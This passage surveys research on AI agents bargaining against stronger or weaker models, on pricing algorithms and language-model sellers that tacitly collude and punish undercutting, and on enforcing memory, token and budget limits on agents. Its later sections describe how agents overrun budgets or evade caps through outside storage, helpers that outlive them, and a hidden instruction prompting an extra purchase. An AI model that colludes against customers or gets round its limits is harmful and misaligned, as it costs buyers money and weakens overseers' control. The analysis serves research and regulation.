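A developer who limits its own agents will usually have to let them deal with agents without such limits. Apart from the groups that mixed short and long histories, the closest evidence comes from trials in which a strong language model faces a weaker one. Most of these trials involve bargaining, where both sides gain from a deal but each wants better terms.

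### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a trial with real goods in December 2025. Its report, *Project Deal* (2026), describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone.

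Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned of the difference only after completing a survey. They then exchanged goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

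Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each effect was about an eighth of the mean price. If the two effects add up, an item would cost $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, and 23 cents less between two Haiku agents than between two Opus agents.

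These estimates may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because they cover only completed sales and Opus may have found better trading partners. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. That doesn't show that weaker agents reduce trade overall, since Opus users may have made some of the deals Haiku users missed.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that the deal favoured neither side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what their Opus agent had achieved and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce.

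This could matter for repeated dealings, because players in the theorems start punishing when they observe a defection. A price a few dollars too high is much harder to spot than a defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so an owner whose agent keeps getting poor terms may never retaliate or replace the agent.

A better prompt may not make up for a weaker model either. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on how often their items sold or how much they paid as buyers. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

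### Opening offers and knowledge of the other side

Some of the stronger model's advantage may come from its first offer. In one mixed market, an Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. In the other, a Haiku agent offered the same ruby for $40 and settled for $35.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found that first offers strongly predicted final prices when copies of the same model bargained over an item. With both prices measured relative to the range acceptable to the two sides, the rank correlation was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers also tended to open at 50 or another round number, whatever the item had cost them.

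When Ríos and colleagues paired six models in negotiations, some consistently did better than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to out-earn its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini captured little in either role. In a game where one player proposes how to split 100 units and both get nothing if they fail to agree, Gemini kept an average of 83.35 units against GPT-4.1 mini. General benchmarks would not have predicted all of these results, because GPT-4.1 mini scores close to GPT-4.1 on them but did much worse in the negotiations. The ranking also varied by role, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the second-best seller but a poor buyer.

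Knowing more about the other side doesn't necessarily help an agent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some runs, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The table gives each side's average result, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible contract for that side.

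| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller this information helped the buyer. The seller's result clearly didn't improve, and its drop of 0.044 may be chance. The agents' written reasoning showed that they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but they then made concessions on those points without getting enough in return. Requiring agents to state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted for it didn't bring their contracts closer to the best available ones.

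*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test of 13 language-model agents, points to a similar gap between having information and using it. Smaller agents struggled to use information about their counterpart's type even when the test revealed it. Grok 4.20 judged its counterparts' types more accurately than any other model, but its earnings were only average.

In Ben-Porath's proof, a player first identifies its opponent and then plays the best reply. Current models often manage something like the first step without the second. Their advantage over weaker models therefore seems to come from more ordinary skills, such as setting a good opening price and holding out for it.

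### What a limit might cost both sides

In Project Deal, whatever one side gained on the price of an item, the other side lost. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a problem in which poor bargaining can also shrink the joint surplus, the combined profit of the two firms. A buyer who privately knows whether demand will be high or low negotiates with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The joint surplus is largest when they agree on the right quantity.

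Liang and Xu tested nine models in three tiers from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself. Delay reduced the agents' payoffs, so the table shows the share of the best possible joint surplus they achieved with and without that reduction.

| Tier | Joint surplus achieved | After the cost of delay | Average rounds | Contracts that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
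| Flagship | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

On these figures, restricting both sides to baseline models would reduce their joint surplus by about 8%. If delay reduces the surplus as much as the experiment assumed, they would lose almost nothing from the restriction, because flagship models bargain for longer.

Results varied widely among the baseline models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers, achieved 98.7% of the joint surplus. The other two, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini, lack this ability and achieved 89.8% and 84.6%. They also signed nearly all the contracts that lost money for one side. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weak models, which would protect individual owners from such contracts. But these contracts account for less than 2 of the 9 percentage points of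 surplus that the baseline models lose on average. The rest comes from failed negotiations and poorly chosen quantities.

A limit on only one side has a different drawback. Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and reported the profits of each. The next table presents the choice of model as a game between two owners, who each buy half of the time and sell the other half. It shows average profit per deal, with the row owner's first.

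| | Other owner uses GPT-5.2 | Other owner uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses GPT-5.2** | $767, $767 | $878, $621 |
| **Uses GPT-5-mini** | $621, $878 | $716, $716 |

If both owners switch from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-mini, each loses $51 per deal, or 6.6%. If only one switches, that owner loses $146, or 19%, and most of that money goes to the other owner, who gains $111.

In the table, each owner earns more with GPT-5.2 whatever the other uses, and both do best when both use it. The table therefore doesn't describe a prisoner's dilemma, although it is laid out like one. The owners would have no reason to agree on a limit unless the stronger model cost much more to run. A limit could help more in a game like Li and Shirado's, where reasoning led the models to contribute less.

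The effect also differs by role, which the averages don't show. When both sides use GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2, buyers earn $48 more per deal and sellers earn $150 less, so a firm that only sells would lose more than the two sides lose combined.

Equally capable models wouldn't necessarily split the surplus evenly. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 21% of it when selling to Google's flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. The instructions in each prompt specified how quickly delay would reduce the two sides' payoffs. These rates accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split, while model tier accounted for 8%.

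### Smaller models and imposed limits

Replacing a model with a smaller one changes more than how much it can compute. GPT-5-mini also differs from GPT-5.2 in what it has learned, whereas capping GPT-5.2 would leave its training unchanged.

In a test that comes closer to a cap, Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 against itself at three levels of reasoning effort. Lowering the effort from high to low hardly changed the joint surplus (97.7% and 97.2%), and any change in how it was divided was small enough to be chance. But negotiations took longer, at 2.95 rounds instead of 2.53. After accounting for delay, the share of the surplus achieved fell from 78.5% to 70.7%.

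A moderate limit on a capable model's reasoning may therefore hurt results less than switching to a weaker model, at least when delays matter little. But both sides always had the same setting, so the test doesn't show whether an agent with little time to reason would lose to one with more. It also provides little evidence about limits as tight as those in Neyman's theorems. An agent that could carry only a few dozen bits from one round to the next would struggle to remember the offers already made.

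Bargaining also lacks the repeated play that makes limits useful in the theorems. A negotiation ends with the first agreement, so the agents have no later round in which to punish a defection and no last round of cooperation to exploit. These trials can suggest how much an agent would lose by being limited, but not whether the limit would produce cooperation.

### Mixed models in a repeated dilemma

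*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one of its six games, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Ordering the expensive meal is always better for the individual, but everyone gets 2 points if all do so and 3 if all order the cheap one. In each of ten rounds, the agents announced what they would order and could then order something else.

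Five copies of Llama-4-Maverick nearly always ordered the cheap meal and averaged 2.99 points, while five copies of GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal and averaged 2.00. The table shows the results when one Llama agent joined four agents of another model and announced first.

| Other four agents | Llama agent's average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

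When the other agents said they would order the cheap meal, the Llama agent tended to order it too, but the others ordered the expensive one. This pattern held from the first round through the tenth, even though the Llama agent saw every order and recorded how far it trusted each of the others. It could have guaranteed itself 2 points per round by always ordering the expensive meal.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the models reading the announcements differently, since the Llama agent seemed to treat them as commitments. They didn't test whether general capability was the cause. The result also depends on the game, since the largest gap in their public goods game was 0.45 points. The gap does show that an agent can cooperate almost perfectly with copies of itself and still do very badly among other models.

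### Why modest gaps were enough

Ben-Porath's threshold suggests that a stronger player needs exponentially more states to gain an advantage in matching pennies. In these trials, a model one or two tiers above its opponent gained one. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what a weaker player can guarantee itself with the best strategy that fits its machine.

The theorems guarantee a player only its security level, which in bargaining is the zero gain it gets by walking away. Any contract that leaves both sides better off than that can be an equilibrium outcome. A Haiku user who overpaid by $2.45 may still have gained from the purchase. Because the theorems don't guarantee the weaker player any share of the gains above its security level, even a small difference in skill can shift the division.

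The Llama agent's case is different, because it earned less than its security level. A one-state machine that always ordered the expensive meal would have done better. The agent had more than enough memory to follow that strategy but didn't choose it. Even the weaker models in these trials could keep track of a whole negotiation, so much of the difference between current models may lie in their ability to find a good strategy, which most of the theorems don't address.

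In matching pennies, a model can play far worse than its memory allows. The weaker player can protect itself by being unpredictable, and *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether six models could do this. When asked to choose between two options with unequal probabilities, the models almost always picked the likelier one if they reasoned first. When asked to choose each option half of the time and shown their earlier choices, five of the six switched options from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time.

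If a model switched moves in at least 80% of rounds of matching pennies, an opponent could win those rounds by always expecting a switch. The opponent would need only two states, to remember the model's last move. Neyman's method needs about a million states against a ten-state machine that plays an unpredictable sequence.

Access to a random number generator brought all six models close to the required probabilities. But when Foster made the generator optional in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, four of the six remained exploitable. An opponent that exploited patterns in their play could earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used the generator in most decisions and showed no significant weakness.

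## Pricing algorithms that cooperate against customers

Sellers who compete on price face a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the others, but all earn more if they all keep their prices high than if they all cut them. Their customers are better off when this cooperation fails.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market where two sellers each pay 1 to supply a unit, and customers can buy from either or not at all. In a single round, self-interested sellers would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. The table shows the sellers' profits at these two prices, calculated from the paper's demand formula, with the row seller's profit first.

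| | Other charges 1.93 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charges 1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **Charges 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

If both sellers switch from the lower price to the higher one, their combined profit rises by 0.23. Customers' benefit, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, falls by 0.39. Economists call this collusion when sellers keep the price high by punishing anyone who undercuts it, and tacit collusion when they do so without communicating.

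### Learners that remember one period

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each seller's program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period. It kept a table with a value for each of its 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices, or 3,375 values in all. Each value estimated the future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updated one of them:

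new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new situation)

The learning rate α ranged from 0.025 to 0.25, and the factor of 0.95 made future profit count slightly less than current profit. The programs usually chose the price with the highest value but sometimes picked one at random, which they did less often over time. They started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate.

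The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0% at the competitive price and 100% at the monopoly price. Once the programs' behaviour had settled, the average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and experimentation tested. In the main setting it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per period.

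To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the undercut. Both then raised their prices gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. The undercut reduced the undercutting program's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%. None of the programs learned grim's permanent punishment, probably because their random experiments would have kept triggering it.

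A seller that remembers no prices can't punish a rival for cutting its price. The online appendix to *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion* (2020) reports a profit gain of only 18.5% for such sellers. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest allowed price would alone produce a gain of about 12%.

Once a program has finished learning, it needs to remember only the last pair of prices between periods, which takes less than 8 bits. A cap of 76 bits, the most that the 1994 theorem covers in a game of 10,000 rounds, would therefore not prevent this collusion. But the market had no known end, so the memory limit did not cause the collusion.

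### Doubts about learning and realism

The programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle at the midpoint of the tested settings, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues say, however, that profits began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but most of it returned in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

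A deeper objection is that high prices may result from poor learning. *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves that in a broad class of games, including the prisoner's dilemma and price competition, only strict Nash equilibria are stable in the long run when programs keep experimenting. Xu and Zhao conclude that programs charge high prices because the programs haven't learned enough to find the competitive equilibrium.

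The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In about half of the sessions in their main setting, each program played a best reply to the other, and programs lost only 0.2% on average by not doing so. Both findings may hold, because programs that stop experimenting can stay in an outcome that further experiments would eventually upset. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners with bounded memory lock in high prices, in some cases by using a version of the grim strategy.

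Other studies found high prices that punishment can't explain. Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied sellers that cannot see each other's prices. If the sellers' experimental prices happen to rise and fall together, each seller loses fewer customers by raising its price than it would by raising it alone, so it misjudges demand and charges too much. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024) found much less collusion among Q-learners with one period of memory than among those with none. Taking away sellers' memory is therefore not a reliable way to protect customers.

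The result also depends on the learning method. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners kept a profit gain of more than 77% when customers saw no difference between the two products. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs other than Q-learning in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded a method called UCB had reached competitive prices, but two sellers using UCB stayed close to the highest price allowed.

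### Language-model sellers

Language models can collude without the long learning period. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents raised prices above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, though they were not told to coordinate. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how far prices rose.

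Bichler and colleagues tested which parts of a pricing agent's record led to high prices. At first, each agent set a price every period after reading a long record that included its rival's prices. Prices ended near the monopoly level, and shortening the record did not lower them. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the record with a summary roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. The excess fell to 13% of the monopoly level when agents had only summaries, couldn't see rival prices and updated a set of price probabilities every 50 periods. Each result comes from five runs, which varied widely.

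The content of the record therefore mattered more than its length. But even a summary can contain enough information for collusion. Banerjee (2023) compressed recent prices into a few states that recorded price levels and the direction and persistence of the rival's price changes. Deep-learning sellers given only these states still learned to charge high prices and to punish.

Hiding prices from one seller may not prevent collusion either. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full record with one that saw only a summary of its own results. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge slightly less. Over the last 100 periods, the market price averaged 0.26, compared with a ceiling of 0.36 and a competitive level of about 0.13 or less. The agent with less information took 71% of the profit. This was a single run,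 but it shows how a limited agent can benefit from collusion sustained by a better-informed one.

### Sellers with unequal models

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of inequality with versions of the model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" sellers to give weight to future profit.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
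| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Two patient sellers, one with a model less than half the size | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Prices hardly fell when the sellers used models of different sizes, although the sellers took longer to settle. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Unequal information reduced prices much more, as Keppo and colleagues had predicted, because a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably detect undercutting or threaten to punish it. Limiting the capability of one seller's model may therefore do little for customers if that seller can still see its rival's prices.

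To compare models from different companies, Lee had four sellers use the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each company allowed. The sellers saw the last 20 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column shows how well customers did, on a scale where 0 is as well as under a monopoly and 1 is as well as under competition.

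| Models in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.94 |

Customers did best in the market with one of each model, the only mixed market that Lee found to be clearly less collusive than the average unmixed one. But customers can also suffer when sellers fail to cooperate. The GPT sellers drifted to prices above the monopoly level, which hurt both their customers and their own profits.

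The sellers that gained most followed price increases that others had started. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and pulled market prices up. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini ended at an average price of 1.85 with a profit gain of 59%, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 87%. After the first 30 periods, Gemini cut its own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts. A seller can therefore profit from collusion by following another's high price, which makes it harder to decide who should be liable.

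### Evidence from real markets

The clearest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. As Lee reports, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that the programs were responding to each other. Lee also cites Musolff, who found that Amazon sellers' price changes followed patterns consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology.

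These studies rely on observed prices, and firms seldom reveal how their software works, so the studies can't establish whether the programs learned to punish, as Q-learners did in the simulations, or whether people designed them to avoid price wars. There is even less evidence on language-model sellers, whose use Keppo and colleagues consider too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

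### What competition law covers

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors. When Q-learners arrive at high prices by trial and error, neither they nor their owners have made an agreement. Recent American cases instead concern competitors that share software or data.

*AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that on 29 July 2026 a US appeals court ruled that guests of Atlantic City casino hotels had plausibly alleged collusion by the hotels. The guests allege that the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The court also said that using an algorithm is not necessarily anticompetitive.

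The US Justice Department is also pursuing RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and a federal court let a group of states continue their own case. A department official advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go. Following that advice would not stop two sellers' programs from cooperating if each program learns separately from public prices.

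Calvano and colleagues point out that regulators who suspect collusion can demand the pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager.

### When a regulator would want the opposite limit

Whether cooperation between agents is desirable depends on how defection affects outsiders. A seller defects by lowering its price, which benefits customers. But if companies defect by cutting safety precautions to get ahead of each other, they harm outsiders, and a computational limit that sustains cooperation could protect those people.

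People may disagree about which kind of case they face. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from competition law so that they can slow development together. A coordinated slowdown could reduce risks to the public, but it could also protect the companies from competitors, as the administration implied by calling the request "moat-digging".

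For pricing agents, the right limit depends on whether the sellers know when their dealings will end. Suppose two suppliers compete for exactly 100 contracts and can charge only the two prices in the first table. As in the prisoner's dilemma, two grim suppliers can charge the high price every time if both are capped at 2 to 99 states, but without a cap both charge the low price throughout. A regulator acting for the buyer would therefore want either no cap or one so tight that suppliers can't punish at all. The regulator would avoid the caps in between, which a designer would choose to promote cooperation.

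Most shops and online sellers compete with no known last round, so extra memory gives them no new reason to undercut. A regulator would instead have to restrict what they can learn about their rivals, for example by limiting the data that an online marketplace supplies to pricing agents. But sellers can often look up public prices anyway, and the mixed results from hiding prices suggest that the regulator should test such a rule in markets with several kinds of agent before relying on it.

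The same language model may set prices in one task and coordinate safety precautions in another. A limit built into the model would apply to both, so a regulator who wants cooperation in only one would have to set the agent's limits separately for each use.

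## Imposing a limit and checking that it holds

To limit an agent in one particular use, a designer has to turn the theorems' quantities into settings that software can enforce. The theorems mostly count states, while engineers measure memory in bits and a language model's input in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, so an agent that needs s states needs log₂ s bits, rounded up.

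| Carried from one round to the next | Bits | States |
|---|---|---|
| A count of 100 rounds | 7 | 100 |
| The last 2 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 16 |
| The last 80 rounds | 160 | 4^80, or about 1.5 × 10^48 |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 17 | 100,000 |
| A note of 1,000 such tokens | About 16,600 | 10^5,000 |

### Counting with a short record

An agent can have many states and still count poorly. An agent that recalls only the last 80 rounds has far more states than it needs to count to 100, but it can't count that far while both players cooperate. Once its record shows 80 rounds of mutual cooperation, another round of cooperation leaves the record unchanged, so round 81 looks the same as round 100.

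Against grim, an agent that remembers only the last m rounds must therefore defect by round m + 1 or cooperate to the end. By the rule for small caps, two grim players are in equilibrium at the standard payoffs if m is at most N − 2, or N − 3 if the agents can toss coins during play. In a game of 100 rounds, a designer could let each agent see the last 97. This works only if the players punish every defection, because if they overlooked a few, an agent could use its own moves to keep track of the round.

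A cap on all of an agent's memory is much harsher. To stop an agent from counting 100 rounds, the designer must limit it to 99 states, which is less than 7 bits. Storing a price of up to $1,000 in cents takes 17 bits, so the agent couldn't remember the last offer. The larger caps in the 1994 theorem allow 76 bits in a game of 10,000 rounds, enough for about nine characters of text. An agent that keeps a conversation of 50,000 tokens carries over about 830,000 bits, and the same formula would allow that much memory only in games of about 110 million rounds.

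### Hiding the clock or hiding the end

Both kinds of limit fail if the agent can see the round number. Neyman describes automata whose moves can depend on the round as well as on their state. The argument for constant defection then applies again, however few states the automata have, because a player can use the round number to decide when to start defecting.

It is hard to remove every clue to the time or round number from useful work. Messages are dated, invoices are numbered, and an agent that has earned 3 points per round and sees a balance of 297 can work out that round 100 comes next.

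Hiding or randomising the end date avoids this difficulty. If a platform ends the game with a probability of 1% after each round, the game lasts 100 rounds on average. Two grim players can then sustain cooperation even if defecting on a cooperator yields as much as 201 points instead of 5, and even if they can remember everything and read any clock. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, the rule for small caps would require a cap of one state to withstand that temptation, and an agent with only one state cannot punish defection.

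With a random end, the platform can't promise that a game will finish by a given date. Fewer than 1% of these games last more than 500 rounds, but if the players all knew that the game would stop at round 500, backward induction could start from there. Some dealings, such as a lease or a tender for 100 deliveries, have an end that nobody can hide. A cap could help most in these cases, but the agent can probably get the count from a calendar or a delivery number. A cap is therefore the better tool only when the length is fixed and known, the platform controls everything the agent reads, and the agent can do its job with very little memory.

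### Limits that developers already use

Developers already limit agents in many ways, mostly for reasons other than cooperation. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compares eight frameworks for building agents. All eight let developers limit an agent's running time and number of steps, and offer at least partial limits on tokens. The paper proposes adding a formal contract that gives each agent a budget for tokens, calls to outside services, time and money, along with conditions for success and for stopping. It opens with an incident in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

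Such controls affect cooperation in different ways. A context limit restricts how much text a model can process at once, and software usually stays within the limit by dropping the oldest text. This works like a limit on recall, because each defection stays visible for a fixed number of rounds, which gives the other player time to respond.

Wiping the memory at regular intervals can undermine cooperation. If two agents both know that they will forget everything after every tenth round, their long relationship becomes a series of ten-round games, each with a known end, so backward induction rules out cooperation. Resets at random moments would be less harmful. If the chance of a reset after each round is 10%, the agents have a 90% chance of keeping their memory into the next round, well above the 50% that grim needs at the standard payoffs.

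Ye and Tan point out that developers usually create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, so sanctions against an individual agent have little effect. Their system instead stops an agent that exceeds its budget. Agents could still punish one another effectively if each new agent inherited the record of its owner's earlier agents.

A token budget limits total computation but hardly limits an agent's ability to count rounds. At $10 per million tokens, an agent that writes down the round number using five tokens in each of 100 rounds spends half a cent. The cost of keeping count would prevent a last-round defection only if the agent gained less than half a cent by defecting.

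A budget can also create the problem that the theorems are meant to solve. If it allows 50 calls and each round uses one, the agents have a known last round, which they may not have had before. Ye and Tan's system also shows agents how much of their budget they have used so that they can plan, but they can use the same information to track how close the last round is. A designer who wanted both to control spending and to sustain cooperation could give each agent a fresh allowance every round and leave out the running total.

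### How firmly a budget holds

Ye and Tan distinguish budgets stated in an agent's instructions from limits enforced by outside software. Models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight. Outside software can stop an agent between calls to a model, but the number of tokens a call used is usually available only after the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. A limit on the number of calls can be exact, but an agent may exceed a token limit by the length of one call unless the developer also caps the length of each answer.

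In a test on 70 programming problems, pairs of agents with a 50,000-token budget and at most three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than pairs with up to six rounds and no budget. They solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%, a difference that chance could explain. In another test, agents solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles with no extended reasoning and a 30-second time limit, and 86% with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. These results show that developers can impose moderate limits with a tolerable loss of performance. They provide little evidence about caps of a few dozen bits, and Ye and Tan did not test whether budgets made agents with different owners cooperate.

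Limits can also cut an agent off mid-task. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, report complaints from users who hit a usage limit and wasted tokens on unfinished answers. In a repeated game, the partner may not be able to tell whether an agent has run out of budget or stopped cooperating. A partner that treats silence as defection, as in Mor and Rosenschein's model, would then punish an agent that had only run out of tokens.

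In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) argues for more flexible budgets. An operating system stops a program that exceeds its limit, whereas an agent could weigh its budget against the value of its goal, do a simpler job when the budget runs low, or negotiate for more. That flexibility may suit cost control, but it would weaken a limit meant to sustain cooperation. If an agent can get more memory whenever the gain from defecting in the last round justifies it, its partner has no reason to rely on the limit.

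Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, come closest to proposing limits as a safety principle. They recommend building systems from many specialised agents, each with deliberate bounds such as a small context window, a fixed computing budget, restricted permissions or a ban on outside communication. They also consider softer bounds, such as charging for computation. Their main aim is containment, because a narrow agent should be easier to test and monitor, and its failures should do less damage.

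Hyland and colleagues expect institutions such as auctions, voting rules and reputation systems, rather than the bounds themselves, to make agents cooperate. They also list collusion among the agents as a danger. Their reasons for limiting agents would therefore hold even if Neyman's mechanism never worked in practice.

### Memory outside the agent

A cap on an agent's memory does little unless it covers all the storage the agent can use. An agent with 6 bits of its own and access to 10 bits elsewhere has 16 bits in total, so it can be in 2^16, or 65,536, combined states rather than 64. The extra 10 bits could be in a file, a calendar, a website or another agent's memory. This storage need not be intended to evade the limit, since most useful tools store something.

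Helper agents raise the same difficulty. If an agent can start ten others, each with the same cap, the ten together can still use ten times as many bits as one. Foster notes that such agents can outlive the one that started them and pursue goals of their own. To limit total spending, Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent hands out never add up to more than its own. Their system never broke that rule in 50 trials with three agents. A designer could apply the same rule to bits of memory, but would have to know about every helper.

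Hyland and colleagues see a related risk in the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work. If it has unrestricted information and authority, it recreates the single powerful system that the bounds were supposed to prevent. In a repeated game, an orchestrator that remembered the round number could tell a very limited agent when to defect.

A shared platform can draw the boundary around an agent more reliably than the agent's owner can. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype called Omega that runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine. The agents have no direct network access. They send every message, tool request and long-term memory entry through the platform, which applies a policy written by the user or developer. One policy lets an agent buy an item only once, even if a hidden instruction prompts it to buy a second.

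Omega's policies can limit which tools an agent uses, how often it calls them and which agents it contacts. They don't limit how much an agent saves to memory or what it can infer about the date. A designer could add such rules, since the memory already passes through the platform. But they would cover only what happens on the platform, so the agent's owner could still run a second agent elsewhere.

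### Why a developer might drop the limit

Even a limit that works technically may not last if developers gain by removing it. Suppose two agents play the standard game for 100 rounds, and the limit is 97 states, which is tight enough to sustain cooperation even if only one agent has it. If only one has it, the other defects in round 100. If neither has it, both defect throughout. The table shows the developers' totals, with the row developer's first.

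| | Other keeps the limit | Other drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the limit** | 300, 300 | 297, 302 |
| **Drops it** | 302, 297 | 100, 100 |

A developer who drops the limit gains 2 points if the other keeps it and loses 197 if the other has dropped it too. This makes the game chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A developer who could visibly drop the limit first would give the other good reason to keep it.

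The developers' choice becomes a prisoner's dilemma when cooperation requires both agents to be limited and an unlimited agent can exploit a limited one. Suppose the limit makes an agent less useful, so its developer loses 4 points. If both developers keep the limit, each gains 10 points from cooperation. If only one does, the agents don't cooperate and the unlimited one takes 9 points from the other. The next table compares each outcome with having no limits.

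| | Other keeps the limit | Other drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the limit** | 6, 6 | −13, 9 |
| **Drops it** | 9, −13 | 0, 0 |

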